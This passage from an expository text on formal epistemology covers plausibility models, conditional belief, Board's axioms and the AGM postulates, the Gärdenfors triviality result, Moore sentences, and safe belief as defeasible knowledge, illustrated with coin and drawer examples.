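| Bob knows which face is up | yes | yes |
| Alice knows which face is up | no | no |
| Alice believes that the coin lies heads up | yes, truly | yes, falsely |
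| Alice believes that Bob knows it lies heads up | yes, truly | yes, falsely |
| Alice knows that Bob knows which face is up | yes | yes |
| Bob knows that Alice believes heads | yes | yes |

Removing one comparison from Bob's ordering is enough to change what he knows. The model needs only two states because Alice sees him look. If he had looked in secret, she would have a false belief about his information cell, and the model would need more states to represent it.

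### Endless chains of more plausible states

In a finite model with comparable states, every non-empty set has a most plausible member, so well-foundedness matters only when there are infinitely many states. Suppose somebody has written down a whole number, and Ann finds each number more plausible than the one below it. Let sₙ be the state in which the number is n. Each state sₙ₊₁ is then more plausible than sₙ, so no state is most plausible. Every sentence is therefore vacuously true at all the most plausible states, and Ann believes every sentence, including contradictions, even before she receives any surprising news.

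One way out is to change the definition of belief. Friedman and Halpern describe a clause, going back to Lewis, on which something holds by default if it is true from a certain point on. For an ordering in which all states of the cell are comparable, the clause for belief is:

Bφ is true if and only if the cell contains a state s such that φ is true at every state at least as plausible as s.

If the cell has most plausible states, this agrees with the original definition. When φ is true at all of them, any one of them can serve as s. Conversely, if some state serves as s, the most plausible states are at least as plausible as s, so φ is true at them.

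Under the new clause, Ann's beliefs are consistent. She believes that the number is at least 5, since this is true from s₅ on, but she does not believe that it is even, since even and odd numbers alternate forever. Any finite number of her beliefs can be true together, because each is true from some state on, and all of them are true at the furthest of these states.

But her beliefs cannot all be true, because she believes for every j that the number is at least j, and no number is at least every j. Friedman and Halpern use a model of this form, with an atomic sentence for each j, to show that no accessibility relation yields such beliefs. Every state accessible to Ann would have to make all these sentences true, and no state does. So no state would be accessible to her, and she would believe contradictions, which she does not under the new clause.

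The other option is to keep the definition and require well-foundedness, as Board does and as Baltag and Smets do. A weaker requirement would be enough for any given language. Lewis's limit assumption requires a most plausible state only in sets that some formula describes, and Grove's fourth condition on spheres is similarly limited. Baltag and Smets object that whether a structure counts as a model would then depend on the language. Adding a new operator could make more sets describable, and one of these might have no most plausible member, so the structure would no longer be a model. Logicians could no longer compare two languages on the same class of models. Board likewise wants to keep the states and orderings independent of the language that describes them.

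This independence has a price, which Board's own work illustrates. He constructs a structure with one state for every maximal consistent set of formulas, so that it contains every combination of beliefs that his basic axioms allow. Such a structure is useful in game theory. Players often try to explain an opponent's move as rational, and a model that leaves out some possible beliefs also leaves out some explanations. Yet the structure is not well-founded. In one of its orderings there is a state at which φ is false. A more plausible state makes φ true, but the agent does not believe it. At a still more plausible state she believes φ without believing that she believes it, and the chain continues in this way for ever. (Her lack of introspection is possible because the basic axioms do not include R3's principles.)

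The definition of belief still works despite the chain, because any formula true at some conceivable state has a most plausible conceivable state where it is true. The limit assumption would therefore allow the structure, but R2 excludes it. Choosing between the two conditions makes no difference to the laws of belief, since Board proves that the same axioms are complete for the well-founded structures and for this one. Friedman and Halpern show, for their own more general models, that any formula about belief alone that is true somewhere is true in some finite model. This no longer holds once the language can also express time or quantify over individuals, and in those languages belief without most plausible states follows different laws.

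### Equally plausible and incomparable states

If s ≤ t and t ≤ s, the two states are equally plausible: the agent has compared them and found nothing to choose between them. If neither holds, they are incomparable. In the models above, states can be incomparable only when the agent can tell them apart. But an agent may also have no view about how two states in the same cell compare. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, mention conflicting criteria as one source of such cases. (They write the order the other way round, so that the most plausible states are maximal.)

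Suppose Ann's friend has not arrived. The train may be late, it may have been cancelled, or the friend may have forgotten. Ann thinks a late train more plausible than a cancelled one, but she cannot compare either with forgetting. Board's definition requires a most plausible state to be at least as plausible as all the others. No state meets this condition, so Ann believes everything. A modeller who wants to allow incomparable states must therefore count a state as most plausible when no other is strictly more plausible. The most plausible states are then the one where the train is late and the one where the friend forgot, so Ann believes the train was not cancelled.

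If she had instead found a late train and a forgetful friend equally plausible, her beliefs would be the same until she learned that the train was not late. With the tie, forgetting is as plausible as a late train and so, by transitivity, more plausible than a cancelled one. Ann therefore concludes that her friend forgot. If forgetting is incomparable with the other two, both remaining states are most plausible, and she no longer believes that the train was running.

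In the second case she has given up a belief in response to news that was compatible with everything she believed. This violates the AGM postulate of Vacuity and also rational monotonicity, the principle that an agent that believes ψ, and does not believe φ to be false, still believes ψ on learning φ. Van Benthem and Smets count this principle as an advantage of connected orderings, in which all states of a cell are comparable. Their paraphrase, that someone who believes p and q will still believe q after learning that p is false, is too strong, since Bob's ordering in the steel subsidy example was connected and he gave up q. Still, Ann's response is not obviously irrational, because she had ruled out a cancelled train only because a late one seemed more plausible, and she now knows that the train is not late.

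Baltag and Smets argue that the plausibility ordering is connected. An agent told that the actual state is s or t either settles on one or does not, and if she does not, Baltag and Smets treat the states as equally plausible, so no two states are incomparable. But Ann would not settle between forgetting and a late train, or between forgetting and a cancelled train, while she would choose the late train over the cancelled one. By this test, forgetting is equally plausible with each of the train states, though they are not equally plausible with each other. The ordering is therefore connected but not transitive, and the disagreement becomes one about transitivity. Baltag and Smets regard transitivity as a consistency requirement on a rational agent's conditional beliefs. Booth and Varzinczak, whose intervals allow overlaps of this kind, give it up.

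Friedman and Halpern give a practical example from circuit diagnosis. Their circuit is an adder, which sums binary digits and has five components: two XOR gates (X₁ and X₂), two AND gates (A₁ and A₂) and an OR gate (O₁). An engineer sets its inputs and finds both outputs wrong. Three sets of faults would explain this without including any unnecessary fault: X₁ alone, X₂ with O₁, and X₂ with A₂. If she assumes that all components fail independently with the same very small probability, a smaller set of faults is always more plausible, and she believes that X₁ is the culprit. If she has no idea how the failure rates compare, she can rank one set of faults as more plausible than another only when the first is a proper subset of the second. The three explanations are then incomparable, and she believes only that one of them is right. This partial ordering makes her appropriately cautious, since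 believing that X₁ is the culprit would require an assumption about failure rates that she has no grounds to make.

Friedman and Halpern nevertheless think the usual argument for partial orderings is much weaker when a model also represents knowledge. Instead of having one partial ordering, an agent can consider several connected orderings possible. Ann might be unsure whether forgetting belongs above both trains or below both. She would then believe only what holds on both rankings. If she learns that the train is not late, forgetting is most plausible on one ranking and a cancelled train on the other, so she is undecided, as she would be with the partial ordering. But this solution gives up R3, since Ann's ordering now varies between states she cannot tell apart.

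Partial orderings have their own drawback in models with several agents. If two states in the same cell can be incomparable, the ordering no longer determines the cells. If h and t were incomparable for Bob, that would no longer show that he had seen the coin, because he might have no opinion about which was more plausible. The model would need a separate indistinguishability relation for each agent.

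### Two other definitions of belief

Friedman and Halpern define belief by comparing the plausibility of propositions. They assign each set of states a plausibility, which can be a number or a member of any partially ordered set, and require only that a set be at least as plausible as each of its subsets. An agent believes φ when she knows that φ is more plausible than not-φ, that is, when φ is more plausible than not-φ at every state in her information cell.

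This covers much more than orderings of states. Probabilities, for example, are plausibilities in this sense, and an agent using them would believe whatever is more likely than not. If three states a, b and c each have probability 1/3, then "a or b" and "a or c" each have probability 2/3. The agent believes both, but she does not believe a, which follows from the two together. To preserve belief in conjunctions, Friedman and Halpern impose a condition that this example violates: for any three pairwise disjoint sets A, B and C, if A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A must be more plausible than B ∪ C.

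An ordering of states satisfies the condition if a set counts as exactly as plausible as its most plausible member. Suppose the cell is finite and the agent has the same connected ordering at every state in it. Then φ is more plausible than not-φ exactly when some φ-state is strictly more plausible than every state where φ is false. This is equivalent to φ being true at all the most plausible states, so the two definitions agree.

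They differ when the ordering varies within a cell. In Friedman and Halpern's example, Alice visits an island with two tribes, the Rightfeet, who usually tell the truth, and the Leftfeet, who usually lie. She meets Bob without knowing his tribe. At states where he is a Rightfoot, her ordering ranks states in which what he tells her is true as more plausible, and at states where he is a Leftfoot, it ranks states in which what he tells her is false as more plausible. When Bob tells her φ, she believes neither φ nor its negation, because neither is more plausible than the other at every state in her cell.

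A single ordering can reproduce Alice's indecision about φ if it makes the truthful Rightfoot and the lying Leftfoot equally plausible and the other two combinations less plausible. On learning Bob's tribe, she would draw the right conclusion. But on this model she knows how plausible she finds everything, and is uncertain only about Bob. Friedman and Halpern want to allow her to be uncertain about what is plausible too. Their example is a person who does not know that San Francisco summers are usually dry. In their model, this is a failure to know one's own ordering, but it could also be described as ignorance of a fact about the climate. The choice depends on what one takes plausibility to be. If the ordering only records an agent's dispositions to believe, the second description seems better, and we can keep R3.

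Bonanno (2018), in *Logics for Belief as Maximally Plausible Possibility*, starts with even less structure. He takes certainty and plausibility as primitive, and allows both a proposition and its negation to be plausible. An agent believes φ when she is not certain that φ is false, finds φ plausible, and does not find not-φ plausible.

In Bonanno's example, Ann relies on experts who each have an opinion on every relevant question, and she is certain what those opinions are. She finds a proposition plausible if at least a fixed number of them believe it. Suppose there are twelve experts and the number is three. If four believe p, then both p and not-p are plausible to her, so she believes neither. If ten believe p, only two reject it, so not-p is not plausible and she believes p. Now suppose ten believe p and ten believe q, but the two who reject p are not the two who reject q. Ann believes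 both p and q. But four experts reject "p and q", which makes its negation plausible, so she does not believe the conjunction. Bonanno regards this flexibility as a merit because it leaves room for the lottery paradox, in which a person may reasonably believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, while also believing that some ticket will win.

To recover belief as truth at the most plausible states, Bonanno counts a proposition as plausible when it is true at one or more of the most plausible states that the agent considers possible. If there are any such states, φ is plausible and not-φ is not plausible exactly when φ is true at all of them.

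The proviso matters for Ann because, for every number, she considers some other number more plausible. Since there is no most plausible state, no proposition counts as plausible on this reading. She therefore believes nothing on Bonanno's definition, not even a tautology, but everything on Board's. Friedman and Halpern treat all infinite sets of numbers as equally plausible and more plausible than any finite set. On their definition, Ann believes exactly those propositions that are false of only finitely many numbers. The clause "true from some point on" gives her the same beliefs.

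## Conditional belief: what the agent would believe on learning something

An agent's present beliefs depend only on the most plausible states in its information cell. The rest of the ordering determines its conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe on learning one thing or another. Board writes B^φ ψ for "the agent believes ψ on learning φ" and gives it a truth clause modelled on Grove's rule for revision:

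The conditional belief B^φ ψ is true at w if and only if ψ is true at every most plausible φ-state in the agent's information cell at w.

If φ is a tautology, every state is a φ-state, and the clause reduces to the one for plain belief. Both φ and ψ can be any formulas of the language, including ones about what this agent or another believes, whereas AGM revision covers only plain facts.

### Two cases on three states

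In the drawer example, the coin lies tails up at t and heads up at s, and at u a thief has taken it. Ann cannot rule out any of these states. Suppose she orders them t < s < u, with t the most plausible, so she believes the coin lies tails up.

Let φ be "the coin does not lie tails up". φ is true at s and u, and s is more plausible, so on learning φ Ann would believe that the coin lies heads up. If the order were t < u < s, she would instead believe that the drawer is empty.

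Now let φ be "the coin does not lie heads up". The φ-states are t and u, and t is the more plausible, so Ann would still believe that the coin lies tails up. This is the right result, because φ is compatible with everything she believed.

B^φ ψ is stronger than belief in the ordinary conditional "either φ is false or ψ is true". Ann believes that either the coin lies tails up or the drawer is empty, because this is true at t. But if she learned that the coin does not lie tails up, she would not conclude that the drawer is empty. B^φ ψ does imply belief in the ordinary conditional. If φ is true at one of the most plausible states in the cell, that state is also one of the most plausible φ-states, so ψ is true there whenever B^φ ψ holds.

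If no state in the cell satisfies φ, B^φ ψ is vacuously true for every ψ, even a contradiction. So B^φ ⊥ is true exactly when the agent knows that φ is false.

### Recovering the ordering

The ordering and the conditional beliefs determine each other. We can recover the order of two states s and t by asking, as Baltag and Smets do to explain plausibility, which one the agent would believe to be actual if told that the actual state is s or t.

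With several agents, the test needs some care, because an agent may be able to tell s from t. At s she would then believe, on learning "s or t", that the state is s, but only because she has already ruled out t. The belief has to be tested at the less favoured state:

s < t if and only if, at t, the agent would believe on learning "s or t" that the state is s.

If she can tell s and t apart, she has ruled out s when t is actual, so the right-hand side is false, as it should be. By this equivalence, an ordering of three comparable states contains only the answers to three yes-or-no questions, or six if we also distinguish ties from strict preferences.

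### Board's axioms and the AGM postulates

Board's basic system, BRS, consists of the first nine lines of the table. The last three are optional additions. The numbers are those of the AGM postulates.

| Axiom or rule | Formula | AGM postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Taut | every propositional tautology | 1, with Dist, MP and RE |
| Dist | B^φ ψ ∧ B^φ (ψ → χ) → B^φ χ | 1 |
| MP | from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ | 1 |
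| RE | from ψ, infer B^φ ψ | 1 |
| Triv | Bφ ↔ B^⊤ φ, where ⊤ is a tautology | follows from 3 and 4 for consistent beliefs |
| Succ | B^φ φ | 2 |
| IE(a) | B^φ ψ → (B^(φ∧ψ) χ ↔ B^φ χ) | follows from 7 and 8, given 5 |
| IE(b) | ¬B^φ ¬ψ → (B^(φ∧ψ) χ ↔ B^φ (ψ → χ)) | 7 and 8; with Triv, also 3 and 4 |
| LE | from φ ↔ ψ, infer B^φ χ ↔ B^ψ χ | 6 |
| TPI | B^φ ψ → B^χ B^φ ψ | none |
| TNI | ¬B^φ ψ → B^χ ¬B^φ ψ | none |
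| WCon | φ → ¬B^φ ⊥ | a weaker form of 5 |

The first four lines together amount to Closure. Suppose χ follows from several sentences that the agent would believe on learning φ. The implication from those sentences to χ is then a theorem, so by RE the agent would believe it on learning φ, and by repeated use of Dist the agent would believe χ as well. By Triv, plain belief is the same as belief on learning something trivial. Succ is the Success postulate, which holds because φ is true at all the most plausible φ-states.

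IE stands for informational economy, the idea that an agent should change its beliefs no more than the news demands. IE(b) covers news that is compatible with what the agent would already believe. On learning φ and such a ψ together, the agent believes χ exactly when it would have believed "if ψ then χ" on learning φ alone. This is the equation T∗(φ∧ψ) = (T∗φ)+ψ, which gives postulates 7 and 8. When φ is a tautology, the same formula gives 3 and 4. (Board's own version has B^φ χ as an extra alternative on the right, which makes no difference, since it implies B^φ (ψ → χ).)

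IE(a) is the principle that if the agent would believe ψ on learning φ, then learning ψ as well changes nothing. It follows from IE(b) when the agent's beliefs on learning φ would be consistent, because ψ is then compatible with them. The exception is when the agent knows φ to be false and so would believe everything on learning it. IE(a) then guarantees that learning φ and ψ together also leads to contradictory beliefs. In the AGM theory, Consistency guarantees this, because only a contradictory φ leads to contradictory beliefs, and adding ψ to a contradiction leaves a contradiction.

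By LE, learning either of two logically equivalent formulas leads to the same beliefs, as Extensionality requires. Board notes that this excludes what psychologists call framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same information when it is worded differently.

*Revisable Justified Belief* breaks IE(a), IE(b) and LE into smaller axioms and proves that the theorems stay the same. One of these axioms is rational monotonicity, in the form ¬B^ψ ¬φ → (B^ψ χ → B^(ψ∧φ) χ), which corresponds to Subexpansion. Another, B^(ψ∧φ) χ → B^ψ (φ → χ), corresponds to Superexpansion, although the paper pairs it with Subexpansion, evidently by mistake.

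The axioms of total positive and total negative introspection, TPI and TNI, correspond to R3, the condition that an agent has the same ordering at every state it can conceive of.

### Why Consistency needs replacing

Board would need a formula like "if φ is consistent, then ¬B^φ ⊥" to turn the AGM postulate of Consistency into an axiom. But φ is consistent when the axioms do not prove its negation, so the axiom would refer to the system it helps define. The AGM theory avoids this circularity by using two languages, one for the facts an agent can learn and one for talking about its beliefs. Consistency is then a claim in the second language about sentences of the first. Board wants a single language, so that agents can learn about beliefs as well as facts.

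Consistency also differs from Board's other axioms in that no condition on the states and orderings can guarantee it. Each of the other axioms holds whenever the states and orderings meet certain conditions, however the basic facts are distributed over the states. But whatever the states and orderings are, a consistent sentence p could be false at every state. There would then be no p-states, so B^p ⊥ would be true everywhere. The only remedy is to include, for every consistent sentence, a state where it is true, as in Grove's models.

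WCon ("weak consistency") requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent after it learns something true. It corresponds to R4, the condition that the actual state is always conceivable. According to Board, the difference does not matter in game theory, because what a player observes during a game is always true. In other settings it matters little under R3 and R4, because a false report leads to contradictory beliefs only if the agent knew that the report was false. For example, Ann can consistently accept the false news that the drawer is empty, since u is in her cell.

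### Completeness

Board proves that each combination of axioms yields exactly the formulas that are true at every state of every structure of a certain kind.

| System | Axioms | Conditions on the structures |
|---|---|---|
| BRS | the first nine lines above | R1, R2 |
| BRSI | BRS, TPI, TNI | R1, R2, R3 |
| BRSC | BRS, WCon | R1, R2, R4 |
| BRSIC | BRS, TPI, TNI, WCon | R1, R2, R3, R4 |

In one half of each proof, Board checks that the axioms are true. In the other, he shows that any formula the axioms do not refute is true at some state of a suitable structure. He builds this structure from formulas, with one state for each maximal consistent set of relevant formulas, so he must derive the ordering from formulas too. For an agent at S, T is at least as plausible as U if some formula ψ is true at both T and U, and everything the agent would believe on learning ψ is true at T. This is another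 form of the "s or t" test, since ψ is true at both states and the agent still considers T possible after learning it.

Baltag and Smets named the subject conditional doxastic logic, where "doxastic" means "concerning belief". In *Conditional Doxastic Models* (2006), they proved a logic of conditional beliefs complete for models they showed to be equivalent to an epistemic version of the AGM theory. Their 2008 chapter gives a completeness theorem for plausibility models with several agents. It also states that any formula true at some state of some model is true at some state of a finite model, and that the logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given formula is a theorem. The procedure searches for a proof and a finite counterexample in parallel, and one of the searches must succeed.

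The logic is equivalent to BRSIC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditional Doxastic Logic* lists its axioms for several agents, which are the one-agent axioms with each belief operator labeled by agent. None of them relates one agent's beliefs to another's, so any combination of opinions that each agent could hold separately is possible.

### "p is true and you do not believe it"

Suppose the coin lies heads up but Ann doesn't believe it, and a friend tells her, "The coin lies heads up and you don't believe it." Let p be "the coin lies heads up". The friend has told her p ∧ ¬Bp, and sentences of this form are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. When Ann accepts the sentence, she comes to believe p. The second half, ¬Bp, is then false, and if she is introspective she knows this.

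Succ, however, makes B^φ φ true for every φ, including the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬Bp. Ann does not believe p at any of the three states, so p ∧ ¬Bp is true only at s, and she believes it conditionally on itself. If B^φ ψ described what she thinks of her situation after learning φ, Succ would imply that she then believes a Moore sentence, which no consistent, introspective agent can do. Such an agent would believe p, and so by positive introspection would believe that it believed p, while also believing that it did not.

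Baltag and Smets resolve the difficulty by taking B^φ ψ to be true when the agent, on learning φ, would come to believe that ψ *was* the case before the learning. Ann would indeed come to believe that the coin lay heads up and that she had not believed it. They call this belief revision static because the agent's beliefs change while the situation they are about stays fixed. To describe what Ann believes about the new situation, we have to change the model, for instance by deleting t and u, and evaluate her beliefs at s in the new model. There she believes p, so the Moore sentence is false.

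The distinction makes no difference when φ and ψ are plain facts, because learning a fact of this kind, such as where a coin lies, does not change it. AGM theory therefore did not need the distinction. But once the language includes belief, a complete description of the world includes what the agents believe, so the world changes whenever their beliefs do.

Board's introspection axioms also need a past-tense reading. They imply that if Ann believes ψ now, then on learning φ she would believe that she believes ψ. This is plainly wrong in the present tense. If Ann believes that the coin lies tails up and then learns that it does not, she will hardly believe that she still believes it does. Read in the past tense, the axioms imply only that she would believe she used to believe ψ, which is the assumption about memory that Board found in R3.

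### Why nesting does not express two revisions

It is tempting to read B^φ B^ψ χ as "after learning φ, and then ψ, the agent would believe χ". *Revisable Justified Belief* derives a law that rules this out:

B^φ B^ψ χ ↔ (B^φ ⊥ ∨ B^ψ χ).

The proof has two cases. If B^ψ χ is true, TPI gives B^φ B^ψ χ. If B^ψ χ is false, TNI gives B^φ ¬B^ψ χ. If B^φ B^ψ χ were also true, the agent would believe a contradiction on learning φ, so B^φ ⊥ would be true. In a model, a fully introspective agent has the same conditional beliefs at every state in its cell, so B^ψ χ is true at all of these states or at none. Restricting attention to the most plausible φ-states therefore makes no difference, provided that there are some.

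So whenever φ is possible for the agent, B^φ B^ψ χ is equivalent to B^ψ χ. Let φ be "the coin does not lie tails up" and ψ "the coin does not lie heads up", with Ann's ordering t < s < u. If she learns φ and then ψ, only u remains, and she should believe that the drawer is empty. But on learning ψ alone she would believe that the coin lies tails up, so B^φ B^ψ "the coin lies tails up" is true even though φ rules out tails. On the static reading this is unproblematic, because after learning φ, Ann correctly believes that learning ψ by itself would have left her believing that the coin lies tails up.

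For these two pieces of news, B^(φ∧ψ) χ gives the right answer. It fails when the second piece contradicts the first, as when a report is later retracted, because φ∧ψ is then true nowhere and the agent would believe everything. Board acknowledges that his language cannot express successive revisions. He could easily add formulas for them, but his revision rule, like the AGM postulates, does not supply the new ordering that a second revision would need. He avoids the problem for games in which players forget nothing, because each thing a player observes implies everything she observed before. It is then reasonable to assume that learning φ and later ψ has the same effect as learning ψ alone.

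### The Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

The idea behind conditional belief is older than belief revision theory. Frank Ramsey wrote in a footnote, which *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) quotes, that two people arguing about "If p will q?" while in doubt about p are adding p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". The modern Ramsey test, due mainly to Stalnaker, is a criterion for accepting a conditional sentence A > B, "if A, then B":

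A > B is in the belief set T if and only if B is in T∗A.

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that this test conflicts with the AGM postulates if conditionals can belong to belief sets like any other sentences. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives a short proof and an example. In the example, an agent has no opinion about whether it is raining in Uppsala or whether it is snowing in Lund. Let G be its belief set after learning that it is raining in Uppsala, H its belief set after learning that it is snowing in Lund, and K its belief set after learning both. It seems reasonable that K should include everything in G and everything in H. Let A be "it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund".

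1. A is compatible with G, so by Vacuity the agent keeps its belief in the rain when it revises G by A. By the Ramsey test, G contains "if A, then it is raining in Uppsala".
2. In the same way, H contains "if A, then it is snowing in Lund".
3. K includes G and H, so it contains both conditionals.
4. By the Ramsey test again, K∗A contains both the rain and the snow. By Success it also contains A, so it is inconsistent.
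5. But A is not a contradiction, so by Consistency K∗A is consistent.

The theorem is often called a triviality result because its assumptions can all hold only if no three belief sets are related as G, H and K are.

Board says that Friedman and Halpern thought one had to stop agents from learning about beliefs to escape this triviality result. He replies that his own logic allows such learning without being trivial, and that one can avoid triviality as long as one does not adopt the Ramsey test as an axiom in the form B^φ B^ψ χ ↔ B^(φ∧ψ) χ.

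Board is right about consistency. The three-state drawer model satisfies every axiom of BRSIC, and in it Ann can condition on any formula without being omniscient or inconsistent. Board is also right that his version of the test would trivialize a logic with full introspection. Let ψ be a tautology and let χ be φ. The right-hand side is then B^φ φ, which is always true, so B^φ Bφ must be true too. By the reduction law, the agent already believes φ, unless it considers φ impossible. The same argument applies to ¬φ. An agent that considered both φ and ¬φ possible would therefore believe both, so no such agent can exist, and every agent must know whether φ is true, whatever φ is.

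Which step of Gärdenfors's proof fails in this logic depends on how one represents the three belief sets. Suppose each set contains everything the agent believes in one of three situations, including its beliefs about its own beliefs. The Ramsey test then holds with B^φ ψ as the conditional, since by the reduction law the agent believes B^φ ψ exactly when B^φ ψ is true. But K no longer includes G. The agent that has learned only about Uppsala believes that it does not believe it is snowing in Lund, and the agent that has learned about both cities no longer believes this. More generally, whenever a consistent introspective agent gains a belief, it loses the belief that it lacked the new one.

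Alternatively, G, H and K might be what a single agent would believe conditionally on each piece of news. Then K does include G and H, but the Ramsey test fails. This is because the conditionals in all three sets describe the agent's dispositions before any news arrived, when it was not inclined to conclude from A that it was raining in Uppsala.

Board therefore avoids the theorem, but with a limitation that he does not mention in his remark. An agent in his logic can learn about beliefs only as they stood before the learning, and no formula expresses which conditionals it would accept afterwards. This brings him closer to his opponents than he suggests. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern argue that AGM revision does not require an unchanging world, only propositions whose truth values do not change. "The block is on the table" can become false, but adding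 "at time 0" fixes its truth value. "Ann does not believe p" can also become false, and the static reading in effect adds the date. The limitation matters little in the cases Board has in mind, such as a client who pays to hear a consultant's opinion, because the consultant's opinion is unlikely to change when the client hears it. It matters much more for an agent's beliefs about itself.

Lindström wants to keep the conditional that the agent accepts after the news, so he locates the error in step 3. He argues that a conditional expresses different propositions in different belief states. Someone may accept that if there is a storm tomorrow the old oak will still stand, then learn that termites have infested the tree, and give up the conditional without giving up any factual belief. K can therefore include all the factual beliefs in G and H without including their conditionals. Lindström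 proves that the Ramsey test is then compatible with Success, Consistency and Vacuity. In his models, every belief state has its own system of spheres, so he can also evaluate a conditional inside another conditional as a second revision. But he stipulates the spheres separately for each belief state rather than deriving the new ones from the old ones and the news.

Leitgeb instead holds that conditionals do not describe anything and have only the inferential role that the Ramsey test gives them. He too concludes that Gärdenfors was wrong to say we must choose between the test and the preservation of compatible beliefs, since both follow from Leitgeb's postulates.

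## Defeasible knowledge: beliefs that no truth would overturn

An agent's conditional beliefs determine which of its present beliefs it would keep after learning a given piece of information. Since the late 1960s, some philosophers have thought that knowledge differs from merely true belief in that it would survive new information, a view developed in response to a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963.

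### Undefeated true belief

On a traditional analysis, a person knows φ when φ is true and the person believes φ with justification. Gettier's cases challenge this analysis. In one, as *Epistemology Notes* tells it, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no evidence about where Brown is. Jones no longer owns a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and his belief in it is justified, yet he does not seem to know it.

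If Smith learned that Jones has no Ford, he would have no reason left to believe his conclusion. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge is undefeated justified true belief, and Peter Klein made a similar proposal in 1971. In this theory, a defeater is a truth that would undermine the person's justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls these propositional defeaters, because they can prevent someone from knowing something even if the person is unaware of them.

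*On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (Stalnaker, 2006) considers a formal account of defeasible knowledge that uses belief revision in place of justification. On this account, an agent knows φ if φ is true, the agent believes φ, and the agent would still believe φ after learning any truth.

Stalnaker's defeasible knowledge is weaker than S5 knowledge because the belief only has to survive news that is true at the actual state. Hans Rott considered a stricter version, in which the belief must also survive misinformation. A belief in φ must then survive the news that the actual state is t, for every t in the agent's information cell, so φ must be true at each of these states. As Baltag and Smets point out, this is S5 knowledge.

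### Truth at every state at least as plausible

Write □φ for "φ is true at every state at least as plausible as the actual one". Baltag and Smets call this safe belief, and they state that it coincides with Stalnaker's definition:

□φ is true at s if and only if, for every proposition P that is true at s, the agent would believe φ on learning P.

For the first half of the proof, suppose φ is true at every state at least as plausible as s, and let P be true at s. Then s is one of the P-states in the cell, so the most plausible P-states are at least as plausible as s. Therefore φ is true at all of them, and the agent would believe φ on learning P.

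For the other half, suppose φ is false at some state t with t ≤ s. Let P be the proposition {s, t}, which is true at s. Since t is at least as plausible as s, t is among the most plausible P-states, and φ is false there. So the agent would not believe φ after learning P.

Stalnaker's requirement that a belief survive all true news implies his other two clauses. Trivial news changes nothing, so the agent must already hold any belief that would survive all true news. The most specific true news, that s is the actual state, rules out every other state, so the belief must also be true at s.

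The first half of the proof assumes that all states in a cell are comparable. The second half uses the proposition {s, t}, but a given language may have no sentence that is true at exactly these two states. Baltag and Smets avoid this problem by counting any set of states as a proposition. Board defines conditional belief only for formulas, so in his framework a belief might be unsafe even if no truth expressible in the language would overturn it. Baltag and Smets's next example contains such a case.

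### Bob's secret look

Suppose Alice and Bob both correctly believe that the covered coin lies heads up, as they did before the referee showed it to Bob. Alice leaves the room, and Bob lifts the cover, against the rules of the game, and sees heads. When Alice comes back, she trusts that he hasn't looked.

Four states are now relevant. Let h₀ and t₀ be the states in which Bob has not looked and the coin lies heads up or tails up, and let h₁ and t₁ be the corresponding states in which he has looked. The actual state is h₁. Alice has a single cell and ranks the states as follows:

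h₀ < t₀ < h₁ < t₁.

She finds it less plausible that Bob cheated than that the coin lies tails up. She also finds heads more plausible than tails whether or not he looked, since looking does not change which side is up. Bob's cells are {h₀, t₀}, {h₁} and {t₁}.

Now suppose Alice learns that if the coin lies heads up, Bob knows that it does. This is true at h₁, because Bob has seen the coin, and it is trivially true at t₀ and t₁, where the coin lies tails up. It is false only at h₀, which Alice considered most plausible. Once h₀ is eliminated, t₀ is the most plausible state, so Alice comes to believe that the coin lies tails up.

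| True news | States left | Most plausible | Alice's belief about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h₀, t₀, h₁, t₁ | h₀ | heads |
| Bob looked | h₁, t₁ | h₁ | heads |
| If the coin lies heads up, Bob knows it | t₀, h₁, t₁ | t₀ | tails |
| Both of these | h₁, t₁ | h₁ | heads |

Baltag and Smets call the conditional a dangerous truth because learning it gives Alice a false belief. Her belief in heads is therefore not safe at h₁, which also follows directly from the ordering, since t₀ is more plausible than h₁. The same belief was safe before Bob looked. Neither the coin nor Alice's opinion of it has changed since, so whether a belief is safe can depend on events the agent is unaware of.

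The case also shows that the choice of language can matter. Suppose the language has a single basic fact, that the coin lies heads up, and can describe Alice's beliefs but not Bob's. Every sentence true at h₁ is then also true at h₀, because the coin lies the same way in both states and Alice has the same conditional beliefs throughout her cell. Whatever truth she learns in this language, h₀ remains possible and she continues to believe heads, even though her belief is not safe.

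Adding □ to the language closes the gap, because ¬□φ can then be the truth that overturns the belief. Suppose □φ is false at s, and let u be one of the most plausible states in the cell at which □φ is false. Then φ is false at some t with t ≤ u. Since t is at least as plausible as itself, □φ is also false at t, so t is among the most plausible such states too. The agent would therefore no longer believe φ on learning ¬□φ. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues use the same device to prove a more general theorem in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*. They restrict the theorem to basic facts because they model learning by deleting states, and a Moore sentence can become false when someone learns it. Here conditional belief is read statically, so the restriction is unnecessary.

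### Introspection

Safe belief is positively introspective because ≤ is transitive. If □φ is true at s, it is also true at every state at least as plausible as s.

Negative introspection fails for safe belief. At h₁ Alice does not safely believe that the coin lies heads up, but she does at h₀, because no other state is as plausible as h₀. Since h₀ is more plausible than h₁, she does not safely believe at h₁ that she lacks a safe belief in heads. She even believes that her belief is safe, because h₀ is the state she considers most plausible. The failure of negative introspection is an advantage if □ is to represent knowledge, since people often think they know something when they do not.

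### S4.3, S4.2 and the definition of belief

Safe belief has the usual truth clause for a modal operator, with t accessible from s when t ≤ s. Because ≤ is reflexive and transitive, the laws of □ include the truth axiom and positive introspection, which together with the distribution law make up the logic S4. Write ◇φ for ¬□¬φ, so that ◇φ is true when φ is true at some state at least as plausible as the actual one. Two further axioms reflect how the more plausible states relate to each other:

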